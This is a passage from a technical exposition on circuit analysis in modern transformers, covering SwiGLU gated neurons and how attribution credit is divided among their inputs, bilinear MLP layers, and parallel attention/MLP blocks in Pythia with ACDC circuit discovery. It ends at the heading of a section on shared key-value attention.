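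The gain for circuit analysis is only partial. No coordinate depends on the length of the whole vector, so components no longer influence each other through a shared scale. But the effects of contributions to the same coordinate still don't add linearly. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and two components each write 1 to a coordinate. The output is $\tanh(2) = 0.96$, and removing either component lowers it by only 0.20, because $\tanh(1) = 0.76$. The two removals together account for 0.40 of the 0.96. One can still freeze the layer by recording the ratio of output to input, but this takes a separate number for each coordinate. In a model as wide as GPT-2 Small, that is 768 numbers per token at every such layer, whereas LayerNorm needs one. These ratios also change with the input, so they cannot be folded into the weights like the fixed scales in the fine-tuned GPT-2 models.

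## SwiGLU neurons, which multiply two inputs

Every MLP neuron is still nonlinear after the normalization scale is fixed. In GPT-2, a neuron takes one number from the residual stream and applies a nonlinear function to it. Most newer models use gated neurons, which take two numbers and multiply them. The usual design is SwiGLU, which is now standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026).

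### One neuron, three weight vectors

Let $x$ be the normalized stream at the entrance to the MLP. Biases aside, a GPT-2 neuron reads one direction, $w$, and adds $\mathrm{GELU}(w \cdot x)\,v$ to the stream. A SwiGLU neuron has two reading vectors and adds

$$\mathrm{Swish}(g)\,h\;w_{\text{out}}, \qquad g = w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x, \quad h = w_{\text{in}}\cdot x$$

Here $g$ is the gate value, $h$ is the linear input, and the number in front of $w_{\text{out}}$ is the neuron's activation. Swish multiplies $g$ by a sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1 as $g$ increases. The result is close to $g$ when $g$ is large and positive, close to zero when $g$ is very negative, and has a minimum of −0.28 near $g = -1.28$. Gemma models use GeGLU, a variant with GELU in place of Swish, and the same analysis applies with slightly different numbers.

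GELU never falls below −0.17, so every large activation of a GPT-2 neuron is positive. The linear input of a SwiGLU neuron has no such floor, so the activation can take either sign:

| Gate value | Linear input | Activation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive, any size | $g=2,\ h=3$: 5.28 |
| Positive | Negative | Negative, any size | $g=2,\ h=-3$: −5.28 |
| Negative | Positive | Negative, at most 0.28 times the linear input | $g=-1,\ h=3$: −0.81 |
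| Negative | Negative | Positive, with the same limit | $g=-1,\ h=-3$: 0.81 |

Researchers often describe a neuron from the texts that activate it most. One list is enough for a GPT-2 neuron, but for a SwiGLU neuron, a list of the largest positive activations leaves out every text on which the neuron strongly subtracts $w_{\text{out}}$. The list can also mix opposite cases, since a gate value of 2 with a linear input of 1.6 gives the same activation, about 2.8, as a gate value of −1.28 with a linear input of −10. The examples need to be sorted by the signs of both inputs. The labels "positive" and "negative" are also arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ flips the sign of every activation without changing the model's behaviour.

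Ignoring the cases in which the gate is nearly shut can leave out a substantial part of the activation. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, measured gate values in small SwiGLU models. At 30 million parameters, the 5% of gate values above 0.88 produced 55% of the total squared activation, and the many small and negative values produced the other 45%.

The product also means that no single weight vector describes what the neuron responds to. Write $a$ for the activation. A small change in $x$ affects it through

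$$\nabla_x a = h\,\mathrm{Swish}'(g)\,w_{\text{gate}} + \mathrm{Swish}(g)\,w_{\text{in}}$$

With $g=2$ and $h=3$, the gradient is $3.27\,w_{\text{gate}} + 1.76\,w_{\text{in}}$. With $h=-3$, it becomes $-3.27\,w_{\text{gate}} + 1.76\,w_{\text{in}}$, so moving the input along the gate vector can raise the activation in one context and lower it in another. The gradient of a GPT-2 neuron always lies along $w$.

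### Dividing a product between its inputs

Suppose a researcher uses gradient times input to trace a SwiGLU neuron's activation back to the heads and neurons that caused it. If the gate value is 2 and the linear input is 3, Swish gives 1.76 and the activation is 5.28. Gradient times input assigns 5.28 to the linear input, which is reasonable on its own because the activation is proportional to that input. But it also assigns 6.54 to the gate, so the two scores add up to 11.83, more than twice the activation.

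Part of the excess comes from the curvature of Swish. At $g=2$ its slope is 1.09, but the ratio of its output to its input is only 0.88. RelP's identity rule for activation functions replaces the slope with this ratio by holding the sigmoid factor constant. This lowers the gate's score to 5.28 and makes the total exactly twice the activation.

The remaining factor of two comes from the multiplication, and Arora and colleagues explain it with Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. If multiplying a function's input by $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha^k$, then gradient times input sums to $k$ times the output. A gated neuron with a fixed sigmoid factor has $k=2$ because both of its inputs scale with the residual stream. A linear layer has $k=1$, so its scores sum to the output. LayerNorm has $k=0$, so its scores sum to zero, which is the relevance collapse described earlier.

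The doubling compounds with each gated MLP, so an attribution that passes back through five of them comes out 32 times too large. The route through the most gates can therefore dominate the ranking merely because of the doubling. The half-rule corrects this by halving the gradient at every product. In code, Jafari and colleagues replace the product with half of itself plus half of a constant copy, which leaves its value unchanged. Each input then receives 2.64, and the total is again 5.28.

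Other methods also restore the total but divide it differently:

| Method | Gate | Linear input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 6.54 | 5.28 | 11.83 |
| Identity rule | 5.28 | 5.28 | 10.57 |
| Identity rule and half-rule | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from zero | 2.94 | 2.34 | 5.28 |
| Hold all of $\mathrm{Swish}(g)$ constant | 0 | 5.28 | 5.28 |

The equal split is therefore a convention. Setting either input to zero removes the whole activation, so the neuron does not get half of its output from each. Symmetry does favour the half-rule. Once the sigmoid factor is fixed, the activation is a constant times $gh$, and swapping $g$ and $h$ changes nothing, so a fair rule should treat them alike. But this symmetry holds only in the approximation, because in the actual neuron only the gate passes through Swish.

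Researchers do not apply the convention consistently either. An attention head also multiplies two things that depend on the residual stream, an attention weight and a value vector. Arora and colleagues hold the attention weight constant, which gives all the credit to the value, yet they split the credit equally in gated neurons. Both choices keep the total credit the same, but only the equal split gives any to a component that just controlled how much of a signal passed through.

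The half-rule also assumes that the alternative to the current activation is zero. Circuit studies usually compare two prompts, and then the rule can be wrong even about the total. Starting again from a gate value of 2 and a linear input of 3, suppose the second prompt gives the values in the first column:

| Gate value, linear input on the second prompt | True change in activation | Ordinary gradient | Identity rule and half-rule |
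|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −5.28 | −11.83 | −5.28 |
| 1, 1 | −4.55 | −6.80 | −3.08 |
| 2, 1 | −3.52 | −3.52 | −1.76 |

If only the linear input differs between the prompts, the ordinary gradient is exact and the half-rule captures half of the change. The ordinary gradient is also more accurate for very similar prompts, because the product is nearly linear over a short distance. The half-rule's error compounds across gates, so components whose effects run through many gates can be ranked too low.

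The measured benefit of the half-rule depends on the test. Halving the gradient at products accounted for much of the improvement in circuit finding that Edin and colleagues reported. But Arora and colleagues compared RelP with ordinary edge attribution patching on five tasks in Llama 3.1, using whole heads and MLP blocks as nodes, and found no difference in average error. Both methods scored 0.08 on a measure of how far the behaviour of circuits of different sizes differs from the full model's. Neither experiment tests the half-rule by itself on a single gated neuron, where the arithmetic shows its strengths and weaknesses most clearly.

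### Six kinds of gated neuron

The angles between a gated neuron's three vectors give some idea of its function, although no single vector describes it. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) classified neurons by whether they write to a direction that they also read. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, and counted vectors as aligned above 0.5 and opposed below −0.5. They ignored the sign of the gate vector's similarity to the other two, because flipping both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ reverses that sign without affecting the model.

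| Class | $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ | $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ | Example neuron in OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Aligned | Same line | Promotes "review" when the stream already favours it |
| Conditional enrichment | Aligned | Perpendicular | Promotes "well" after "Oh" |
| Depletion | Opposed | Same line | Suppresses "again" where "meanwhile" or "instead" comes next |
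| Conditional depletion | Opposed | Perpendicular | Promotes "these" where "these days" would fit |
| Proportional change | Perpendicular | Same line | Promotes "when" if the stream favours words about time |
| Orthogonal output | Perpendicular | Perpendicular | Promotes "there" after "here or" |

Suppose a conditional enrichment neuron's gate vector represents "a verb comes next" and its other two vectors represent "review". When a verb is likely, the neuron strengthens whatever the residual stream already contains along the "review" direction, whether that favours the word or opposes it. Because of the gate, it does little when a verb is unlikely. A conditional depletion neuron with the same gate would weaken that component instead.

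Gerstner and Schütze classified every MLP neuron in 12 models: Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 (1B and 3B), OLMo (1B and 7B), Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 (0.5B and 7B) and Yi 6B. In Llama 3.2 3B, which they regard as representative, a quarter of the neurons write to a direction they read. The share reaches half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons do conditional enrichment. Late layers have fewer such neurons, and those tend to do depletion or proportional change. All 12 models follow the same broad pattern, in which the median cosine between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end.

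The remaining three quarters of Llama 3.2 3B's neurons are classed as orthogonal output, but many have a cosine slightly above or below zero rather than clustering around it, so they write partly to a direction they read but miss the threshold. Two random vectors in a space of several thousand dimensions have a cosine of only about 0.02 in absolute value, so even moderate alignment is far more than chance would produce. Perfect alignment is also rare. An enrichment neuron typically writes something related to what it read, so it might write "Dublin" on reading "Ireland".

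In GPT-2, by contrast, neurons that oppose their own input direction occur mostly in the earlier layers, as Gerstner and Schütze note based on the cosines in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). Findings about GPT-2's neurons are therefore a poor guide to gated models, even for this basic property.

In most gated neurons the two reading vectors are nearly perpendicular, but the case studies suggest that they can still detect related things. The "well" neuron detects signs of "well" through both vectors, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. If the two reading vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, a concept in direction $(1,1)$ has a cosine of 0.71 with each. A neuron with a single reading vector responds to half of all directions. This one is more selective, because a strong positive activation requires both coordinates to be positive, which is true of only a quarter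 of directions.

The "again" neuron shows why both signs matter. It usually removes "again" from the stream, and its largest positive activations often fall on punctuation. But on the word "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, the gate value is slightly negative and the linear input is positive, so the activation is negative and the neuron promotes "again". A researcher who treated Swish as zero for negative inputs would miss this reversal.

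These descriptions are tentative. Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons that promote or suppress a specific set of tokens, preferring the clearest examples, and all six are in OLMo's last few layers. They have not yet ablated the neurons, so only the weights support their proposal that conditional enrichment neurons build up facts about a subject in the early-middle layers.

### Treating the gate as the neuron

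The simplest workaround is to study the gate and ignore the linear input. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) do this in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* when they look for the concepts that activate a neuron. They chose the gate vector because Swish's output is mostly positive, which simplifies the analysis, but they note that their method would work equally well on $w_{\text{in}}$.

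The method rotates the vector towards nearby directions that strongly promote or suppress a few tokens and barely affect the rest. It then describes each direction in words. To test a description, a language model writes 40 texts that match it and 40 that don't, and the description passes if the neuron is significantly more active on the matching texts. In Llama 3.1 8B, 71% of the descriptions passed in layer 18 and 58% in layer 22. In two layers of Gemma 2 2B, 46% and 47% passed. The random baseline was between 17% and 25%.

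So the gate vector carries information about when a neuron fires. It carries less information about the effect of that firing, because the gate value largely determines how much of the linear input passes through, while the sign of the linear input determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts $w_{\text{out}}$. The test also uses each neuron's highest activation on a text, so a concept that drives the activation strongly negative would fail the test even though the neuron responds strongly to it.

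Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, show that a gated neuron looks simpler when only its gate is considered. They ranked the earlier neurons and attention outputs that feed each neuron, kept the most influential and replaced the direct contributions of the rest with their averages. To compare GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-0.5B layer by layer, they treated Qwen's gate as the neuron, leaving out the value it multiplies. A small fraction of the earlier neurons and attention outputs was enough to predict activity in both models.

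To test whether the whole model still worked, Knittel and Pfister had to restrict the inputs to Qwen's linear branch as well. They compared their targeted ranking with a cruder one that keeps the most variable components regardless of which neuron receives them. In GPT-2 Small and Medium, the targeted ranking's advantage shrank only when they kept between 5% and 10% of the inputs, while in Qwen it shrank at 15% to 25%. They attribute the harder test in Qwen to the second branch, although the two model families also differ in training, normalization and position encoding.

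### Circuits made of gated neurons

Researchers can include a gated neuron in a circuit without choosing between its two inputs. Arora and colleagues use the activation itself, $\mathrm{Swish}(g)\,h$, as the node. This activation multiplies a fixed output vector, so the neuron's output is as simple to handle as in GPT-2. The product is a problem only when they trace attribution back through the neuron to its inputs, and for that step they apply the half-rule.

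Earlier circuit studies often treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as its "neurons" and found that circuits needed far too many of them. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the output matrix. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, this made circuits about 100 times smaller, even without RelP. The reduction was similar in Gemma 2 2B, and circuits were also much smaller in Gemma 2 9B.

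The neurons also reveal intermediate steps. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas and kept the 257 neurons whose scores were each at least 0.5% of the total for the five highest logits. They used automatically generated descriptions to pick out 23 of these and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capital of a different state.

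Changing the activation of one neuron from the "say a capital" group was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions of this type. This is strong evidence for the neuron's role, because the test changes the activation in the original model and doesn't depend on how the half-rule divides credit.

The connections are harder to interpret than the neurons. For subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues started from 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 edges to preserve over 80% of the model's performance. The edges also depend more on the attribution rules, since each score has to pass back through a gated neuron. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that even a reasonably complete set of neurons is too large for a person to interpret easily. The 23 neurons picked by hand are less than a tenth of the Dallas circuit.

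### Avoiding the gate

Transcoders, which researchers use to build attribution graphs, avoid the product by replacing the whole MLP. Each transcoder feature has one input direction and one output direction, like a GPT-2 neuron. A sum of such features can approximate a product, but approximating one SwiGLU neuron may take several. The transcoder describes what the MLP does on the training data, but not how its weights do it. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) calls this approach "circumventing MLPs entirely" and gives it as a reason to change the architecture.

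The proposed change is to drop Swish. A neuron in the resulting bilinear layer has the activation $(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)$. The product is still there, but without the curve it becomes possible to analyse the weights exactly, as Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, showed. Choose an output direction $d$, such as the unembedding vector of a token. The layer's effect along $d$ is

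$$d \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x) = x^\top Q\,x, \qquad Q = \sum_k (d\cdot w_{\text{out}}^{k})\; w_{\text{gate}}^{k}\,(w_{\text{in}}^{k})^\top$$

where $k$ runs over the neurons. Only the symmetric part of $Q$ matters, because $x$ appears on both sides. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $v_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, so

$$x^\top Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2$$

The whole layer is now a sum of squares with no interactions between the terms, and this form can be computed without running any text through the model. For a single neuron with perpendicular reading vectors of length 1, the eigenvectors point along the sum and the difference of those vectors. With inputs of 2 and 3, the terms are $\tfrac12(5/\sqrt2)^2 = 6.25$ and $-\tfrac12(1/\sqrt2)^2 = -0.25$, which add up to the product, 6. The neuron's output therefore increases with the size of the inputs' sum and decreases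 with the size of their difference. The normalization before the layer only divides the result by $\sigma^2$, which leaves its sign and the relative sizes of the terms unchanged.

Pearce and colleagues found a small circuit for negation in a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. One feature in the MLP's output promotes words like "good" after a negation. The matrix $Q$ for this feature shows that it responds strongly only when two input features are active together, one for words like "not" and one that promotes negative words. $Q$ has two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature by itself activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their terms cancel, but adding a negation strengthens the positive term. Together, the two terms have a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation. Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this circuit.

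They also tested models of 162 and 335 million parameters trained on web text. When a feature was active, two eigenvectors were usually enough for a correlation above 0.75. The features came from sparse autoencoders, and the result depended heavily on how long those were trained. In the larger model, training an autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its normalized reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The exact analysis of the weights still depends on choosing the right output directions, and in a deep model that choice relies on data, which bilinear layers were meant to avoid.

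The drop in performance appears small at the model sizes tried so far. Pearce and colleagues trained small models from scratch with each kind of layer. They also converted TinyLlama, an existing SwiGLU model, by fine-tuning it with $\mathrm{Swish}_\beta(g) = g\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta g)$ while lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0. At 0 the sigmoid is always one half, so the gate is linear. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained larger models from scratch and measured how long they took to reach a loss of 3.0.

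| Study | Parameters | Bilinear layers compared with SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues, same amount of data | 30 million | Loss of 1.337 against 1.321; SwiGLU gets there with 6% less data |
| Pearce and colleagues, same training time | 30 million | Loss of 1.337 against 1.336 |
| Riggs, from scratch | About 500 million | Basically the same |
| Pearce and colleagues, converted TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | Loss about 0.05 higher after 400 million tokens |

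The comparison at 500 million parameters is encouraging but informal. Riggs's earlier runs at the size of GPT-2 Small, with variants that also changed attention, did much worse, possibly because the training settings suited the standard design. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that bilinear layers sometimes lag behind SwiGLU in performance and data efficiency, and proposes an activation function that closes the gap while keeping the useful structure of the weights. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) goes further than bilinear layers by also removing the softmax from attention, which makes nearly the whole transformer a polynomial.

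A bilinear model may compute its answers differently from a SwiGLU model even when their losses are similar. Ge and colleagues trained models with a gate that falls back to zero for large positive values, and their loss stayed within about 0.12% of SwiGLU's at 9 and 30 million parameters. Yet removing the response to large gate values from the 30-million-parameter SwiGLU models after training raised their loss by 0.96. Gate values above 0.88 accounted for 55% of the squared activation in those SwiGLU models but only 9% in the models with the altered gate. Each model had adapted to the gate it was trained with. A circuit found in a bilinear model therefore needs to be tested in a SwiGLU model before anyone can claim that both use it. This applies even to TinyLlama, whose bilinear and SwiGLU versions start from the same weights.

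## Attention and MLP blocks that run in parallel

In GPT-2, the MLP of each layer reads the residual stream after attention has added its output. In a parallel block, attention and the MLP read the same stream, and the layer adds both outputs at once. With $N$ for normalization, the two updates are

$$\text{sequential:}\quad x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(N_1(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(N_2(x'))$$

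$$\text{parallel:}\quad x'' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(N(x)) + \mathrm{MLP}(N(x))$$

Running attention and MLP blocks in parallel is a simpler change for circuit analysis than a new normalization or a gate, because only the connections between components differ. A circuit tool needs no new approximation, but it must represent those connections correctly.

### Why designers chose it

GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, used parallel blocks in 2021. Google's PaLM and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B followed in 2022, and EleutherAI's Pythia models share the GPT-NeoX design.

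Engineers adopted parallel blocks mainly for speed. They split a large model across several chips, each of which computes part of every block's output. The chips must add up their parts before the next block can start, a step called an all-reduce. A parallel layer needs one all-reduce in the forward pass, instead of the two that a sequential layer needs. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) report in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that the parallel design raised throughput by 15% in GPT-J's codebase, with similar loss early in training. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) lists further savings in PaLM, which needs only one normalization per layer and can merge the input matrices of attention and the MLP into one larger multiplication.

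When the two blocks run in parallel, the MLP does not receive the output of attention in the same layer. *Investigating the Role of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformers* (2023) argues that this does little harm to the model, because attention's output is small compared with the residual stream.

Cohere still uses the parallel form. *Command A* (2025) reports that parallel blocks perform as well as sequential ones and have much better throughput. The model also has SwiGLU neurons, GQA and three sliding-window layers for each layer of full attention. Cohere's 3.35-billion-parameter multilingual model, described in *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026), has parallel blocks too.

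### Fewer edges and half the depth

A head in a parallel block has no edge to the MLP of its own layer. Suppose a model has $L$ layers of $H$ heads, and count each head and each MLP as one node with one input. With $n = H + 1$ nodes per layer, the parallel graph has

$$E = n^2\,\frac{L(L-1)}{2} + 2nL + 1$$

edges. The first term counts the edges between different layers. The second counts the edges from the embedding to every node and from every node to the logits, and the last is the embedding's direct edge to the logits. A sequential graph has $LH$ more. For 12 layers of 12 heads, the formula gives 11,467, which is the number that Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, report for Pythia-160M.

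| 12 layers of 12 heads | Sequential | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Edges from heads to the MLP of their own layer | 144 | 0 |
| All edges | 11,611 | 11,467 |
| Longest chain of blocks | 24 | 12 |
| Routes from the embedding to the logits | 9.5 × 10¹⁶ | 5.7 × 10¹³ |
| Residual stream states per position | 25 | 13 |

The missing edges make up only 1.2% of the graph's edges, but many routes run through them. In a sequential layer, a route can skip the layer, pass through one of the 12 heads, pass through the MLP, or pass through a head and then the MLP, which makes 26 options. A parallel layer removes the 12 options that pass through a head and then the MLP, leaving 14. Over 12 layers, this reduces the number of routes by a factor of about 1,700.

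The loss of depth affects any computation in which a head copies information to a position and an MLP then processes it there. If a head in layer 5 copies "Dallas" to the last position, the MLP in layer 5 can use it in GPT-2, but in Pythia the first MLP that can use it is in layer 6.

Parallel blocks also remove a point where researchers can intervene. TransformerLens is a library for reading and replacing activations, and its *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the residual stream after attention as one of the points where researchers can do this. In a parallel block, no component takes $x + \mathrm{Attn}$ as input, so that sum is not a separate step of the computation. Researchers can still patch the residual stream before or after the layer, or the output of attention or the MLP.

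### One scale for both branches

Black and colleagues meant to apply a single LayerNorm before both branches, as GPT-J does. By mistake, their code applied two, with separate learned weights:

$$x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1(x)) + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}_2(x))$$

GPT-NeoX's developers noticed the second LayerNorm too late to restart the training, and later tests on small models showed no difference in performance. According to the *gpt_neox* documentation of the Penzai model library, Pythia uses the GPT-NeoX architecture. Its layers also have two LayerNorms, but Makou and colleagues write Pythia's update with only one.

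This discrepancy does not affect freezing the scale. Both LayerNorms read the same $x$, so they compute the same mean and the same $\sigma(x)$. They differ only in $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which fold into the matrices of their own branch, so one number per token and layer is enough for both. For a 14-token prompt, freezing every scale in Pythia-160M takes 13 × 14 = 182 numbers, compared with 350 in GPT-2 Small.

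Sharing a normalization scale between attention and the MLP also removes some interference. A first-layer head in Pythia-160M changes 12 later scales at the same token position, half as many as in GPT-2 Small, and doesn't affect the MLP in the same layer.

### What the missing edges carry in sequential models

Let $a$ be the attention output in a sequential layer, and include the normalization in the function $\mathrm{MLP}$. Attention then contributes to the layer's output both directly and through the MLP:

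$$a + \big[\mathrm{MLP}(x + a) - \mathrm{MLP}(x)\big]$$

A parallel layer lacks the part in brackets. When $a$ is small, that part is close to $J a$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the MLP at $x$. So even a small attention output can matter if the MLP is very sensitive to changes along $a$.

In *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) measured the size of the bracketed part relative to that of the MLP's output in each layer. They then switched some layers of trained sequential models to the parallel form, without retraining, and recorded the rise in loss.

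| Model | Layers switched | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 18 with a small MLP response | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4 with a large MLP response | 0.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 with a small MLP response | 0.009 |
| Mistral 7B | 4 with a large MLP response | 0.71 |

In half of GPT-2 Large's layers, the edges from attention heads to the MLP in the same layer carry very little that the model needs, but in a few layers they are important. So the claim that attention's output is too small to matter holds for many layers but not all. These numbers don't measure what Pythia has lost, because a model trained with parallel blocks from the start can do the same computation one layer later. Command A's equivalent performance suggests that such models do this well.

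### When a tool assumes the sequential graph

A small example without normalization shows the problem. Suppose the stream is the single number 1, and the MLP maps an input $z$ to $\max(0, z)$. A head writes 2 on the first prompt and 0 on the second.

| | Sequential model | Parallel model |
|---|---|---|
| MLP input, first prompt | 3 | 1 |
| Output, first prompt | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Output, second prompt | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
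| Effect of patching the head | −4 | −2 |

Some tools patch edges by rebuilding each node's input as the sum of all earlier outputs. If such a tool uses the sequential graph for the parallel model, it feeds 3 to the MLP and gets an output of 6 instead of 4, so it changes the model's computation even when no edges are patched.

A gradient-based tool does not change the output, but it scores an edge from the head to the MLP that does not exist. It multiplies the change in the head's output, −2, by the slope at the MLP's input, 1, to give this edge a score of −2. Adding this to the correct score of −2 for the head's direct edge to the output doubles the head's apparent effect.

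Researchers can detect the rebuilding error by running the tool without patches and comparing the result with the model's normal output. This comparison misses the gradient error, so they also need to check the list of edges. In TransformerLens, the setting for parallel blocks, `parallel_attn_mlp`, is off by default (*transformer lens.HookedTransformerConfig*), so anyone who configures such a model by hand has to turn it on.

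### Circuit discovery on Pythia

Makou and colleagues looked for the circuits that five Pythia models use for a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again, and the model must predict the target. They used ACDC, an algorithm from 2023 that tests each edge of the model's computational graph in turn. It replaces what one node sends to another with the value from a prompt without the repetition, and deletes the edge if the model's predictions barely change.

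In preliminary tests, the original ACDC code produced what Makou and colleagues call "metric collapse" on Pythia. They mention this while discussing parallel blocks, which makes a wrong graph the obvious suspect, but they give no cause. They also saw numerical discrepancies on Pythia with a lower-precision number format, so there are other candidates. They switched to AutoCircuit, a library with its own version of ACDC and a `parallel_attn_mlp` setting that builds the right graph. ACDC then found circuits that kept most of the models' accuracy:

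| Model | Edges in the graph | Extra edges if sequential | Edges in the circuit | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 48 | 436 | 85.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 144 | 1,396 | 96.3% |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 384 | 3,444 | 96.8% |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 128 | 939 | 94.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 384 | 2,097 | 94.1% |

A sequential graph has few extra edges compared with the whole graph, but they amount to 10–18% of the size of these circuits, so a tool that wrongly kept most of them would noticeably distort the result.

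The usual way of testing a circuit could also hide the mistake. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each selected node, not just the edges that the algorithm chose, so they don't test the individual edges, including any that the model does not have. Makou and colleagues found that this practice can also inflate a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Gradient-based methods did much worse than ACDC. Edge attribution patching and EAP-IG gave unstable circuits in the preliminary tests. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%. EAP-IG needed up to five times as many edges to recover half of the model's accuracy.

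Parallel blocks probably don't cause this. Makou and colleagues point out that the scores from these methods vary a lot between inputs, and that the methods rank each edge separately, so the top edges may not connect into a working circuit. Both problems can arise in sequential models too. In Jafari and colleagues' tests, ordinary attribution patching did no worse on average for MLP outputs in Pythia than in GPT-2, so those tests give no sign that gradients are less reliable in parallel models.

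### Cleaner layers, less comparable layer numbers

Within a layer, the contributions of attention and the MLP are easier to separate when the blocks run in parallel than when they run in sequence. Removing attention doesn't change the output of the parallel MLP, so the two contributions to the residual stream add without interacting. Rushing and Nanda relied on this when they tested heads in Pythia's last layer.

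Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, used the same separation in Pythia-410M. They removed either all attention outputs or all MLP outputs from a given layer onward and recorded the new rank of the token that the model had originally put first. For the prompt "It would be a good idea to use this technique when", they found:

| Removed from layer | Rank without attention | Rank without MLPs |
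|---|---|---|
| 0 | 346 | 29,138 |
| 1 | 7 | 29 |
| 4 | 8 | 112 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 |

Nishikawa and colleagues conclude that the choice of token depends more directly on the MLPs. The token's rank supports this when the removal starts early, but when it starts at layer 12 or 16, removing attention lowers the rank more. Even at layer 12, removing the MLPs affects the model's confidence more, changing the entropy of its predictions by 5.0, compared with 0.6 for removing attention. The experiment is exploratory and reports results for only two prompts. The effects of attention and the MLPs can also be cleanly separated only within a single layer, because both blocks in the next layer receive a residual stream that the removal has already changed.

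Comparing a parallel model with a sequential one is harder. GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M both have 12 layers of 12 heads, but by the time the stream reaches layer 6 (counted from zero), it can have passed through a chain of 12 blocks in GPT-2 and only 6 in Pythia. No single rule for converting layer numbers would fix this, because the right conversion depends on the computation. A chain made up only of heads, such as one that copies a token in two steps, needs the same number of layers in both models. A chain needs more layers in Pythia only when it includes an MLP that follows a head.

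*Beyond Patching* (2026) shows how difficult such comparisons are. In the task of deciding which of two numbers is greater, it finds two main attention heads in GPT-2 Small. In Pythia-160M, it finds five heads, in layers 5, 7 and 8, and an MLP component in the last two layers that also helps with subject-verb agreement. Pythia's parallel blocks might contribute to this spread, since a head and the MLP that uses its output can't be in the same layer. But the models also differ in training data and position encoding, and factual recall depends on a single, highly specific head in both.

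Models with different circuits may still compute the answer in the same way. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC separately on rare and common words and got different circuits from the same Pythia model, yet each circuit worked almost equally well on the other's words. Comparisons that use Pythia as the baseline for grouped-query models face the same uncertainty. The cleanest test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their blocks run in parallel, then check whether a circuit from one still works when researchers look for the same steps in the other.

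## Attention heads that share compressed keys and values

Parallel blocks change which components can feed one another, but each attention head still has its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention (GQA) and multi-head latent attention (MLA) make the heads less independent to save memory during text generation. GQA shares keys and values within groups of heads, while MLA builds all heads' keys and values from one KV latent per token. Few new models use anything else. Sebastian Raschka's online *LLM Architecture Gallery* covers 138 models, and its page *Attention Mechanism Distribution* lists 96 with GQA or a close relative, 36 with MLA or a variant, and only 4 with the ordinary multi-head attention of GPT-2.

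### The key-value cache

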